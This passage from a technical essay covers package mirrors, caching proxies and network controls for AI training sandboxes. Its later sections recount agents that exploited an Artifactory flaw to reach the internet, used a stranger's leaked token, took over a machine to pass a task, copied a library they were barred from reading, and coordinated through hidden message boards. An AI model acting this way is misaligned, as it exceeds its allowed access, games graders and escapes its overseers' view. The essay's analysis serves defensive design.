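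To prevent this, each task needs its own cut-off date. A single snapshot from January 2026 keeps installs repeatable, but it includes the published fix for almost every older task. The cut-off has to come before the release that contains the fix, and the date of the starting commit is a natural choice. However, Git takes a commit's timestamp from the author's computer. *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown*, a documentation page for the Python package builder Fromager, gives this as the reason the tool exempts Git dependencies from its age limit. The time when the hosting site recorded the pull request, or proposed change, is probably more reliable.

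How often agents find answers this way is unclear. Du and colleagues measured how often agents downloaded the reference fix, but that figure doesn't show how often they installed a later release.

### Packages that do harm

The code that runs during an install is sometimes malicious. In September 2025, a self-replicating worm known as Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. PyPI (2025) warned its own users about the campaign, describing attackers who used compromised accounts to publish many malicious packages and stole credentials to spread further. Installing an infected package ran code that searched the machine for tokens, the secret strings that services use to identify users and check their permissions. With a maintainer's npm token, the worm could publish infected versions of that maintainer's other packages, exposing everyone who installed them.

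A training sandbox should contain no publishing tokens for such a worm to use, and if the mirror is the only reachable server, the worm can't send stolen data to an outside address. But it can still damage the rollout or try to attack the host machine.

A snapshot from before September 2025 contains none of the worm's releases. A snapshot made during the attack keeps the infected files even after the registry deletes them, because it no longer syncs, so its operator has to keep removing known malware. Filtering today's index avoids this problem because the deleted files are no longer in it, but any useful old versions that were deleted are missing too. Both methods therefore need some care over deletions.

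A second danger arises when a language model writes an install command for a package that sounds right but doesn't exist. On an open registry, someone can notice that models keep suggesting the name, register it, and publish malicious code under it. A dated index returns an error for any name registered after its cut-off. A 2021 cut-off is especially useful because few people then had a reason to register names that language models might invent.

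A mirror fixed to a date doesn't help with an established package that has a misleading name. An agent that needs `python-docx` and picks the wrong package, as Repo2Run did, can make the same mistake on the mirror if that package was published before the mirror's date.

### Waiting before a new release gets in

Some tasks need recent packages, so their mirror can't stay fixed at 2021. The operator can instead keep the cut-off a few days behind the present, so that agents can install a release only after it reaches a minimum age.

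The delay helps because malware on public registries is usually removed soon after it is published. sethmlarson notes in *Relative “Dependency Cooldowns” in pip v26.0 with crontab* that removal sometimes requires people to review reports by hand, and a waiting period gives them time to do so. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers and outside helpers, and receives between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects each month.

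The same handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks with uv* recommends a seven-day delay as a practical default for most projects. Its example is the March 2026 attack on the Python package litellm, in which the malicious release was withdrawn within hours. Malware that stays dormant for a month would still get through, and the delay helps little unless someone examines the release in the meantime.

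Software developers have already adopted shorter waits. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* lists a default of one day in pnpm 11 and recent versions of Yarn, both alternatives to npm, while npm's waiting period is off unless the user sets it. When a user sets both a waiting period and a fixed date, npm applies the earlier cut-off, after a change that owlstronaut describes in *fix min release age zero*. An agent or project can therefore add a stricter limit without loosening the existing one.

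Waiting also delays good releases. Potiuk (2026), in *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*, introduced a four-day wait for new package releases in Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. Airflow required a version of the pyodps package that had been released too recently, so Potiuk lowered the requirement to an earlier version.

The waiting period also delays security fixes, which is more serious because the vulnerable version stays in use for longer. The problem is common enough that npm added a warning for when the waiting period blocks a fix that its security check would otherwise install. uv lets users exempt a single package, so they can install an urgent fix at once if they notice that it's urgent.

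A mirror fixed to a date delays security fixes, but this matters less for training than for most software. A rollout's sandbox is short-lived and holds no customer data, and if the operator blocks inbound traffic, outside attackers can't easily reach a vulnerable program in it. Tasks built on 2021 code run software with known flaws anyway. The delay would matter more if the company used the same mirror for its own products, so it makes sense to keep a separate one for rollouts.

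### Size, coverage and staleness

The obvious objection to a full mirror is its size. PyPI needed roughly 215 GB in 2015 (Coghlan, 2015). Its statistics page listed 21.0 TB in May 2024 and 43.6 TB in August 2026. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook gives a lower figure of 36 TB for live files in 2026, plus another 36 TB in cold storage from deleted releases and abandoned uploads.

Even 43.6 TB is manageable for a company that can afford large training runs. It's about as much as 36,000 task images at the average size for SWE-bench Verified, and every task can share the mirror. Additional dates take little extra storage, because they need new index pages but can use the same files. An operator can also leave out six projects that publish TensorFlow's nightly builds, which take up about 1.8 TB, and wheels built for Windows or macOS, which Linux sandboxes don't need. But the bandersnatch filter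 that keeps only the latest few releases of each project would be a bad choice, because old tasks need old versions.

A much smaller mirror can hold just the packages that a set of tasks is likely to need. *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network*, from the documentation for the Python package server velodex, describes filling such a mirror from a requirements file on a connected machine, checking the result and moving it to an isolated network. This has the same weakness as preinstalling packages, because someone has to predict what agents will ask for. In offline mode, velodex returns an error for any missing package, so the operator can at least find the gaps in the server's records.

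Coverage is a harder problem than size. A PyPI mirror supplies only what is on PyPI, and a rollout may also need npm packages, a compiler from the Linux distribution, or libraries from separate indexes such as PyTorch's or Nvidia's. Each source needs its own mirror, and some are easier to copy than others. Debian has mature mirroring tools, including one that can save the state of a mirror at a chosen moment. For npm, GitHub announced in February 2025 that it would retire the change feed that mirror tools relied on, and the replacement at first left out thousands of packages. uv's date option doesn't apply to dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories, and a sandbox that can reach only the mirror can't install them.

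For that reason, a date-fixed mirror suits a set of tasks in one or two languages better than it suits a broad mixture. It can also be combined with prepared images. If the operator puts the compilers and system libraries in the image, a Python-only mirror is enough for most of what the agent will try to install.

The last objection is that a mirror fixed to a date goes stale. PyPI (2025) reported more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects in 2025, or over 10,000 files a day. Bug-fixing tasks based on old code don't need these additions, and the agent is better off without most of them. But a model that practises only with old packages may learn outdated ways of using them. Tasks with a range of mirror dates, some only a week old, would reduce that risk.

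A task that needs a library released yesterday will still fail, and the agent may not find out why. To keep results reproducible, uv omits files hidden by its date option from its error messages. The agent sees only that no compatible version exists, and unless its instructions include the cut-off date, it can't tell a hidden release from one that doesn't exist.

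## The case for a caching proxy that fetches on demand

A caching proxy can supply a library released yesterday, because it contacts the public registry whenever an agent requests a package that isn't in its cache. Nobody has to predict what a task will need or copy a registry in advance. But the rollouts then depend on a server that is online and acts on requests from agents.

### One request through the proxy

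Suppose an agent installs `python-docx` in a sandbox where the operator has pointed pip at a caching proxy. pip asks the proxy for the project's index page. If the proxy has no stored copy, it fetches the page from PyPI, stores it and sends it to pip. Many proxies also rewrite the page's links to point back to the proxy, so the sandbox never has to reach PyPI's separate file host. pip then picks a version and requests the file, which the proxy handles the same way. When another sandbox runs the command, both the page and the file come from storage. Sonatype, which sells the Nexus package server and runs Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, describes this sequence in *Proxy Repository Concepts*.

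Index pages are harder to cache than package files. The file for a given version doesn't normally change, so the proxy can keep it forever, but the index page changes with every release. JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, which documents Artifactory's caching, therefore lists a setting for how long Artifactory reuses a stored page before checking for a newer one. A longer period makes installs more repeatable but delays access to new releases.

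Artifactory also caches failed lookups. If the upstream registry doesn't have a file, Artifactory returns a "not found" error and, by default, repeats that error for the next 1,800 seconds without checking upstream again. Hundreds of rollouts that request the same invented package name would therefore cause only about two upstream requests an hour. If the upstream registry stops responding, Artifactory makes ten more attempts, then treats the registry as offline and by default waits 300 seconds before it checks again.

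A static mirror only returns stored files, whereas a caching proxy interprets each request, decides whether to go online for it, and writes the result to disk. A proxy can also hold credentials. Artifactory, for example, can store a password or access token for each upstream registry, so sandboxes can install from a private registry without seeing the token. But because the proxy fetches on demand, a request from a sandbox can make a more privileged machine act on the internet. The sandbox's isolation therefore depends on the security of the proxy software, which agents at OpenAI broke through in July 2026.

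### What the operator gains

The main advantage of a caching proxy is coverage, which is the weak point of a dated mirror. An Artifactory server can have a separate caching repository for each of PyPI, npm, Debian and many other sources. Each repository starts empty and fetches packages on request, so an agent that discovers a missing compiler halfway through setup can install it and continue.

Fetching on demand matters most for tasks that teach an agent to install packages. If the agent requests the wrong package, the proxy delivers it, as the real PyPI would, and the agent has to work out later why the import fails.

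A caching proxy needs much less storage than a full mirror. PyPI (2026) reports storing about 100 TB of package archives. That is more than the 43.6 TB on its statistics page and probably includes files that a mirror wouldn't copy. Velodex's documentation recommends a cache over a full copy because most of those packages will rarely, if ever, be installed on a given network. For Java, a caching proxy may be the only option, because Maven Central's terms prohibit systematic mirroring and Sonatype blocks addresses that do it, according to Sonatype's *403 Forbidden error downloading from Central Repository*.

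The proxy also gives the operator one place to watch and block downloads. velodex counts every download by project and file. In a training run, such counts would show which packages agents download most often, and the operator could add those to the task images.

A proxy can block packages by name, version or age. Artifactory accepts patterns for the paths it may or may not fetch, although these patterns don't apply to administrators. Sonatype recommends rules that stop a proxy from looking for a company's internal package names on public registries. These rules protect against *dependency confusion*, in which an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a private one and the package manager installs the public one. A separate gateway can apply similar rules. Cloudflare's *Detect and control software package downloads with package registry security* (2026) describes a gateway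 that reads a package's name and version from the download address and allows or blocks the download. The gateway must decrypt the traffic to do this, so the sandboxes must trust its certificate.

One company's experience shows that central blocking is easy to set up. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes how Jurković put a proxy between the company and the public registries to block new npm and PyPI releases until they were seven days old. The proxy refused 71 downloads in the first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases of popular JavaScript tools, so the count shows that the rule took effect but is not evidence that it stopped an attack.

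Fetching on demand brings back drifting versions and downloadable answers, which a fixed date prevents. The proxy can filter by date as a mirror does, with a different cut-off for each task, but then an agent on an old task can't get newly released libraries. That's a reasonable trade for ordinary bug fixes, and tasks that need new software can run without the cut-off.

An operator could also let the proxy fill up and then disconnect it. Artifactory has an offline setting that makes it serve only stored files, so the operator could run each task several times with the proxy online, turn the setting on, and start training. But a stored index page may list a version whose file nobody has downloaded, and if pip picks that version, the install fails. For this reason, velodex's documentation recommends working from a lockfile, but an agent that adds a new package won't have a lockfile for it.

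### What registry operators say about automated installs

Sending every rollout's downloads to a public registry burdens other people, even when every command is legitimate. Some of the organisations that run the registries, including the Python Software Foundation for PyPI and Sonatype for Maven Central, made this point in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) joint letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They complained that automated build systems and short-lived containers often run without caching, and that AI agents are adding to the waste. They asked large users to cache packages and cut redundant traffic.

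OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) reports that coding agents had increased the pressure on package registries by May 2026, and that the registries expected to serve more than 10 trillion downloads that year. That estimate looks cautious, since Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* counts 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from just four registries, with downloads up 51% at PyPI and 65% at npm.

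In August 2026, PyPI reported that it was sending out about 10 petabytes of packages a day. Its review of 2025 gave a total of 1.92 exabytes for the year, or roughly 5.3 petabytes a day, so the daily volume had nearly doubled. A donated network of caching servers handles almost 99% of the requests. But PyPI's bill for the cloud servers behind that network, which Amazon covers with credits, was 69% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, after growing by 25% in the previous eight years.

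PyPI attributes the growth to more people writing Python, more agents installing packages for them, and more automated builds. It doesn't say how much comes from agents and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Still, its first request to users is to cache their installs, and it is considering rate limits for the heaviest users. Sonatype gives the same advice, but it sells caching software and so has a commercial reason to, unlike the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI.

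Maven Central has already begun to enforce limits, which start with the top few percent of users and will tighten over time, according to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*. The first blocks are short, but repeated heavy use can lead to blocks of up to 30 days. Using more IP addresses doesn't help for long, because Sonatype also groups addresses by organisation, as its *Beyond IPs* describes. In late April 2026, the limits hit Bitrise, a company that builds mobile apps for its customers, after what it calls an operational change at Sonatype. Some Android builds could no longer download freely, so Bitrise installed a caching proxy in its data centre.

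Such a block would make installs fail, and the average reward would drop as it did in Huawei's setup failures. Agents would probably retry, which Sonatype warns usually makes the problem worse.

### Download volume for 10,000 sandboxes

The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose 10,000 sandboxes each download 100 MB of packages, about the size of a typical cached environment in SWE-MiniSandbox. They work on 500 tasks, with 20 rollouts per task. Without a cache, the public registries send

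10,000 × 100 MB = 1 TB.

With a cache, each file has to come from upstream only once. Even if no two tasks have a package in common, that makes

500 × 100 MB = 50 GB,

or a twentieth of the traffic. The saving is at least the number of rollouts per task, and shared packages such as NumPy increase it.

If the operator keeps all 10,000 sandboxes busy for a day and each rollout takes 920 seconds, the average in Huawei's test, the sandboxes can complete about 94 rounds.

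| Traffic | One round | One day |
|---|---|---|
| From public registries, no cache | 1 TB | 94 TB |
| From public registries, cache, 500 new tasks every round | 50 GB | 4.7 TB |
| From public registries, cache, same 500 tasks all day | 50 GB | 50 GB |
| From the proxy to the sandboxes | 1 TB | 94 TB |

Without a cache, this one operator would account for almost 1% of PyPI's daily traffic if all the packages came from PyPI. With the cache, its share would be at most 0.05%.

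The scale is realistic. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. But those sandboxes start from images made for each dataset, so they would probably download much less than 100 MB each. At 5 MB each, every figure in the table falls by a factor of 20. The cache matters more when sandboxes install everything at the start, or when agents are building the images. The same report describes agents that set up environments from more than 8,000 repositories, repairing each environment until its code compiled and its tests could run.

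To preserve the saving, the proxy has to fetch a new file only once, even if 20 sandboxes request it at the same moment. It also has to deliver the full terabyte inside the operator's own network. If all 10,000 sandboxes install within ten minutes, that takes about 13 gigabits per second, more than a server with a 10-gigabit connection can send. The operator would need several proxy servers or would have to stagger the starts.

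### Making traffic use the proxy

Pointing a package manager at a proxy takes one setting. ecosyste.ms' *Package registry proxy*, the instruction page for a free public proxy, has users set an environment variable for pip and add a line to a configuration file for npm. But these settings only change where the program looks by default. Anyone with a shell can change them, and other programs may not read them.

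Installs can unintentionally bypass the proxy. The suggested setting for the Go programming language falls back to a package's source repository if the proxy doesn't have the package. Sonatype reports a similar problem with Gradle, a common build tool for Java and Android. Gradle has no strong way to set one package source for all of a company's builds, so many go straight to the public registry even when the company has a cache.

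Enforced routing uses a firewall outside the sandbox that allows connections to the proxy's address and drops all others, whatever the programs inside do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks inside the agent program aren't enough, because it can inspect a command before it runs but can't see what happens once the command starts another program. Installs often start other programs, such as build tools and install scripts. Controls in the operating system apply to every process, however it started.

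| What happens in the sandbox | Settings only | Settings and firewall |
|---|---|---|
| pip runs with its normal settings | Uses the proxy | Uses the proxy |
| The agent names PyPI as the source in its command | Reaches PyPI | Fails |
| Go falls back to the source repository | Reaches the repository | Fails |
| A Gradle build uses its own list of sources | Reaches Maven Central | Fails |
| An install script downloads a file from a website | Reaches the website | Fails |

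An operator needs the firewall to make the proxy mandatory. The operator also needs the proxy settings, because without them the package manager tries to reach a public address and ordinary installs fail. A tool that can't use a proxy doesn't work in a closed sandbox, and some programs make the settings hard to find. Sonatype asks toolmakers to let users choose a proxy without obscure flags or undocumented files.

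Operators should also test the firewall from inside a sandbox, because Amazon's six "egress-denied" sandboxes had the right label and an open network.

### Allowlists by host and by program

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, enforces routing with a gateway, a proxy that checks and forwards connections but doesn't store packages. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, each sandbox has its own network namespace (a private view of the network), and all its traffic goes to the gateway. Even a program that ignores the proxy settings can't bypass the gateway.

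The gateway denies every connection by default. An allowlist entry names a host, a port and the programs that may connect to it. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026) gives an example for PyPI:

- **Hosts:** `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, both on port 443
- **Programs:** `/usr/bin/pip` and `/usr/local/bin/uv`

The list contains both of PyPI's hosts, unlike the list in Harbor's example. To send all installs through an internal package server, the operator replaces PyPI's hosts with that server's name. The name must be exact because OpenShell blocks private network addresses unless the policy lists the specific host or address range.

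Rules that match the program as well as the host give finer control. In another example from NVIDIA, pip can reach PyPI but not GitHub's API, while the agent program can reach GitHub's API but not PyPI. A download script written by the agent would match neither rule.

The gateway identifies the program by querying the operating system's kernel for the file the connecting process is running, and it also checks the processes that started it. It records a hash of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. These checks have no effect if the operator writes an entry that allows every program path.

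Even a careful entry controls only which tool makes the connection, not what the agent installs with it, because the agent can run pip itself with any options pip accepts. Rules about the type of request are a separate setting. I would treat the program check as a way to catch accidents, such as a test script that contacts a registry unexpectedly, and rely on the host list for the boundary.

OpenShell can also ask a person to approve a blocked host while the agent is working. That suits a developer watching one agent, but nobody can answer the requests from thousands of simultaneous rollouts, so the operator has to choose the allowed hosts beforehand. NVIDIA advises starting with a minimal list and reading the log of denied requests. This works well for rollouts if the operator reads the log during a trial run, before the failures affect rewards.

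### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

OpenAI combined most of these parts in the system it used to train and evaluate models, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Each run got its own isolated containers from an internal service called CaaS (container-as-a-service). The agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, as Amazon's and NVIDIA's systems do.

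Containers were meant to get packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, and not from public registries. OpenAI uses the word "mirror", but JFrog calls an Artifactory repository that fetches packages from upstream a proxy.

Packages and web pages took different routes. Depending on the workload, OpenAI could add a service called WebCache, which let agents reach internet content under centrally enforced rules. The rules varied in strictness because some workloads were supposed to run with no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package access. Harbor similarly sets network policy task by task.

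OpenAI gave the agents an Artifactory credential for installing packages, and many workloads shared it. Sharing one credential is simpler than issuing and revoking one for every run, especially across thousands of short-lived containers.

OpenAI says it used internal mirrors to allow necessary installs while reducing direct contact with the outside, and to make the system more reliable. The rate limits at Maven Central support the reliability argument, because a lab that depends on public registries can lose access in the middle of a run. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little information about which model had done what on the network. It describes the result as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

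The shared credential fits poorly with the last of those aims. If many workloads log in to Artifactory with the same credential, the login doesn't show which run made a request. The operator has to work that out from something else, such as the container's network address, and keep records of which run had that address. If each run had its own short-lived credential, the proxy's own log would show which run made each request.

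## What agents do when the permitted path lacks what a task needs

Every way of supplying packages leaves something out. Even a caching proxy connected to every major registry can't supply a data file that nobody published as a package. Restricting the path further limits the damage an agent can do outside its sandbox, but more tasks will then need something the agent can't get.

Agents that can't get what a task needs don't always just fail, which would only waste some compute. OpenAI describes agents in its 2026 training runs that kept looking for another way to get a missing file, and some that earned rewards for using systems they weren't meant to touch. The dispute is therefore about whether a closed network only contains risky behaviour or also trains some of it into the model.

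### How a failed install corrupts the reward

When a task needs a library that the proxy can't supply, an agent may write code that would work on a normal machine but fails the tests at the line that imports the library. The reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Another agent may get the library elsewhere, such as from a server unrelated to the task. Its tests pass, and training makes that behaviour more likely.

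The second error can be large. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group succeeds, the advantage formula given earlier, ignoring the tiny constant δ, gives each successful rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failed one −√(p/(1 − p)). The table lists these advantages for a group of eight rollouts.

| Situation | Rollouts rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|
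| Ordinary task that half the agents solve | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Package missing, nobody gets round it | 0 | – | 0 |
| Package missing, one agent finds a workaround | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four correct solutions, but the proxy fails for two of them | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A lone workaround gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct solution to the ordinary task because it is rare, and in a group of 20 rollouts the ratio would be 4.36. In the last row, two correct solutions count against the model, which may learn that it does better without installing anything. Trainers that calculate advantages differently would get other numbers, but any method that compares rollouts on the same task will favour the only one that scored.

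### The missing files of April and May 2026

On 20 April 2026, agents wrote a file of their own to OpenAI's Artifactory server. This is the earliest sign of trouble in OpenAI's timeline and the first such file the company knows of. OpenAI doesn't say what the agents were working on.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that referred to several Google Drive links. Its sandbox had no internet access, so it couldn't open them, and OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time about how to finish, the agent tried to reach the outside material by exploiting Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a file on the server as a side effect.

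On 12 May, an agent in another training run couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and that it could leave a message in a file on Artifactory. In its note, it named the missing file and asked others to "upload if found!" OpenAI's timeline lists this as the first post on what became a message board. The timeline describes the task as an evaluation, but the main account describes it as training.

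A day later, another agent from the same experiment needed the same file. The experiment had internet access through OpenAI's WebCache service. The agent searched for the file's name, its hash, the protein sequence and related source code, and found nothing. It then guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face, searched that site, and tried to get the file with another user's access token, which was already exposed on the internet.

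Also on 13 May, other agents probing Artifactory began to find such notes and add their own requests. By 26 May, information from the notes had helped agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

The agents left their notes using the shared credential that OpenAI gave them for installing packages, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Posting on the main board that agents set up in July didn't require exploiting a flaw either. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough.

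The spreadsheet links and the protein file weren't software packages, so a complete mirror of PyPI probably wouldn't have helped. Artifactory mattered because the agents could reach it. In a sandbox with no network path, the agent with the spreadsheet would have had far less to try, though it might still have attacked the sandbox itself. The 13 May case doesn't favour opening the network either, because the agent had web access, still couldn't find the file, and then used a stranger's token on an outside site.

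The account of these events comes from OpenAI itself. METR investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but they covered only 26 June to 13 July. Some OpenAI researchers did tell METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. METR also points to reports of such boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

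### Probing during training

After the July incident, OpenAI searched the recorded reasoning of agents in past training runs for similar behaviour. In one of the runs that produced the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their tasks. The published trend covers only part of that run. Across the models involved, probing was particularly common when expected tools or internet access were unavailable or didn't work.

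One agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. Rewarding this workaround is the same error as rewarding a workaround for a missing package.

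Missing tools don't explain every workaround. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the environment that held the original, copied it, and was also rewarded. The task depended on the agent not reading the original, so supplying more files wouldn't have removed the incentive to copy it.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of its runs make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It also finds it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones, because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts. A test suite gives the same reward to an agent that takes a library from another team's server as to one that finds a usable copy already on its disk, though only the second has done good work.

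### Unsolved tasks and the message board

The clearest numbers come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. Some of the flaws may not permit one, and not every task has a reference solution.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700.

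METR explains that agents reach Artifactory, the package server, while exploring widely for ways to trick the grader on impossible tasks. The tasks concern existing software, so the agents often think of downloading another version or looking up instructions online. The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that its task couldn't be done, and it asked for ideas in its opening message.

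Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, and agents can pass some tasks that are impossible as specified. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, well above OpenAI's 22%. Scoring probably accounts for the gap. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent used the specified flaw, but according to METR, OpenAI's version didn't check this, so an agent could pass an impossible task by finding a different flaw. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successful attacks used a different flaw.

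Longer runs may also account for some of the 93%. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the message board more often. An agent stops when it solves its task but may otherwise work until its budget runs out. The effect on an operator is much the same, because an agent missing a file also keeps running.

None of this establishes that tighter access makes agents probe more. OpenAI reports no experiment that gave agents the same tasks under tight and loose network rules. Rewards for workarounds might explain the rise in probing, but a model that was getting better at using computers could produce a similar rise. The ExploitGym figures compare unsolved tasks with solved ones, not closed networks with open ones. Those agents usually lacked a way to attack the program, which no package server could have supplied.

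Opening the network would also make it easier for agents to cheat by finding answers on public websites. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of cheating in training consists of finding answers either there or in version history.

An operator could probably test directly how much of the probing comes from the missing dependency and how much from the network rules. The operator would take tasks with known solutions, remove one dependency from half of them, and run all of them with a closed network, a package proxy and open access. They would then compare how often agents left their permitted area in each condition.

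### Checking that each task can be solved

The obvious remedy is to keep unsolvable tasks out of training. Amazon's check, which runs the reference patch under the job's network settings, would catch a task whose tests need a missing package. But it requires a reference solution, which many ExploitGym tasks lack and office tasks such as the spreadsheet may lack too. For tasks without one, a simpler check could extract the links and file names from the instructions and try to open each from inside the sandbox, which would have caught the Google Drive links.

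An operator can also remove tasks that models never solve, as Huawei did with a screening model that tried each task four times. But four failures are weak evidence that a hard task is unsolvable. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail four times in a row with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and it takes 59 straight failures before that probability falls below 5%. A strict filter therefore removes many solvable tasks, which is a particular problem in an evaluation meant to find a model's limits. The filter also keeps any task that agents can pass only through a workaround, so a person or another model has to read the successful attempts.

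A task can pass the check and become unsolvable later, when the proxy goes down or a registry starts limiting requests. The trainer could discard rollouts in which a download failed, but discarded rollouts don't affect the model, so an agent that was doing badly could avoid the usual penalty for failing by requesting a package that doesn't exist. It would be safer to discard rollouts only when the proxy's own records show an outage.

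### Telling the agent why a request failed

Different failures look much alike from inside a sandbox. The package may not exist, the date limit may hide it, the firewall may block its host, or the proxy may be overloaded. An agent that gets only a "not found" or a timeout has to guess the cause, and will naturally try other commands and servers. A better response would include the reason for the failure, whether retrying could help, and how to report the problem. This takes little work and should prevent many well-intentioned attempts to find the package elsewhere.

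A clear message would do less about agents that already know the limits. The ExploitGym instructions limited agents to the specified flaw and included a warning that other approaches would fail. METR found that agents discussed this rule extensively, made enormous efforts to get round it, and often wrote in their reasoning that their approach was unintended. If a prohibited route still leads to a reward, training will favour the agents that take it, however clear the message is.

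Instructions may still help once a model is trained. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the agent program and standing instructions from Codex. The tendency to attack infrastructure was less than 1% of what it had been with the lighter instructions used for research models. The agent program changed along with the instructions, so the experiments don't show how much of the drop came from the instructions alone. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident doesn't include clearer failure messages.

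### Rewarding a report that something is missing

If the only reward is for a finished spreadsheet, an agent that reports broken links gets the same 0 as one that submits nonsense. The trainer could instead give a partial reward, c, for reporting that the task can't be done. But then an agent gets more reward on average by reporting this whenever its chance of solving the task is below c. If c is 0.3, it would do best to give up on every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving.

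A smaller reward for reporting doesn't fix this, because the advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards. If one of eight rollouts earns c for its report and the other seven earn 0, the report's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, for any positive c. Training would then reinforce a false report on a hard but solvable task as strongly as a workaround that was the only success among the eight rollouts.

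The trainer therefore has to reward reports only when they are true, so it needs to know which tasks lack something. It can make sure of this by deliberately removing a file from tasks it has already checked. It also has to catch workarounds, because if one agent in the group earns a reward of 0.3 for reporting the missing file and another earns 1 by working around the problem, their advantages are about 0.4 and 2.5.

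ExploitGym gives a rough idea of what agents might lose by giving up more readily. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Opus 4.6 also broke into the target 21 times through a flaw other than the specified one, compared with twice for Opus 4.7. The comparison suggests that persistence produced both the extra solutions and many of the unintended routes, though the models differ in other ways too, and using the wrong flaw in a test program is much milder than attacking a package server.

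OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and potential failures, and to exploit weaknesses in tools and graders less often. It also considers long, persistent work crucial to a useful model. Rewarding a model for stopping discourages that persistence unless the trainer can tell which stops were justified.

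## Whether downloads can be allowed without uploads

An agent looking for a missing file can end up writing to someone else's system. Installing a package only requires read access, so an operator might hope to allow downloads while blocking publishing and other uploads. How hard this is depends on the registry. PyPI uses separate hosts for downloads and uploads, while npm and most other services use the same host for both.

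### How five services separate reading from writing

Package managers and Git communicate with servers over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Each request specifies a host, a path on that host, and a type. GET is used to fetch content, and HEAD to fetch a description of it. POST, PUT and PATCH are used to send content to the server, and DELETE to remove something from it. A request may also include an access token.

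The table compares five services and draws on PyPI's *Upload API*, npm's registry reference, Git's description of its HTTP protocol, Docker's *Registry authentication* and Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. Docker Hub, the main public store of container images, follows a standard from an industry group called the Open Container Initiative, so other image registries use the same types of request.

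| Service | Reading | Writing | Token for public content | Token for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | GET from `pypi.org` (index) and `files.pythonhosted.org` (files) | POST to `upload.pypi.org` | None | PyPI API token |
| npm | GET from `registry.npmjs.org` | PUT to the package's path on the same host | None | Token with permission to publish |
| Git over HTTPS | GET, then POST to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` | GET, then POST to a path ending in `git-receive-pack` on the same host | Usually none | Login or token with write access |
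| Docker Hub | GET or HEAD from `registry-1.docker.io` | POST, PATCH and PUT to the same host | Short-lived pull token, available without a login | Short-lived push token, which needs a login |
| Hugging Face | GET from `huggingface.co`, or Git | POST to the same host, or Git | None, except for restricted content | Write token, or a fine-grained token with write permission |

Suppose an operator allows four hosts: `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org`, `registry.npmjs.org` and `github.com`. If an agent tries to upload a Python package, its upload tool connects to `upload.pypi.org`, which isn't on the list, so the attempt fails before any data leaves. But `npm publish` sends its request to the same host that serves npm's installs, so a firewall that checks only hosts lets it through, and only npm's check of the token can still stop it. The same is true of `git push`, because GitHub uses one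 host for clones and pushes.

Even for PyPI, the list doesn't block every change. The `pypi.org` host also serves the website where people register accounts and manage projects, so an agent with someone's login could alter a project there, though it couldn't add a file.

### Filtering by request type and path

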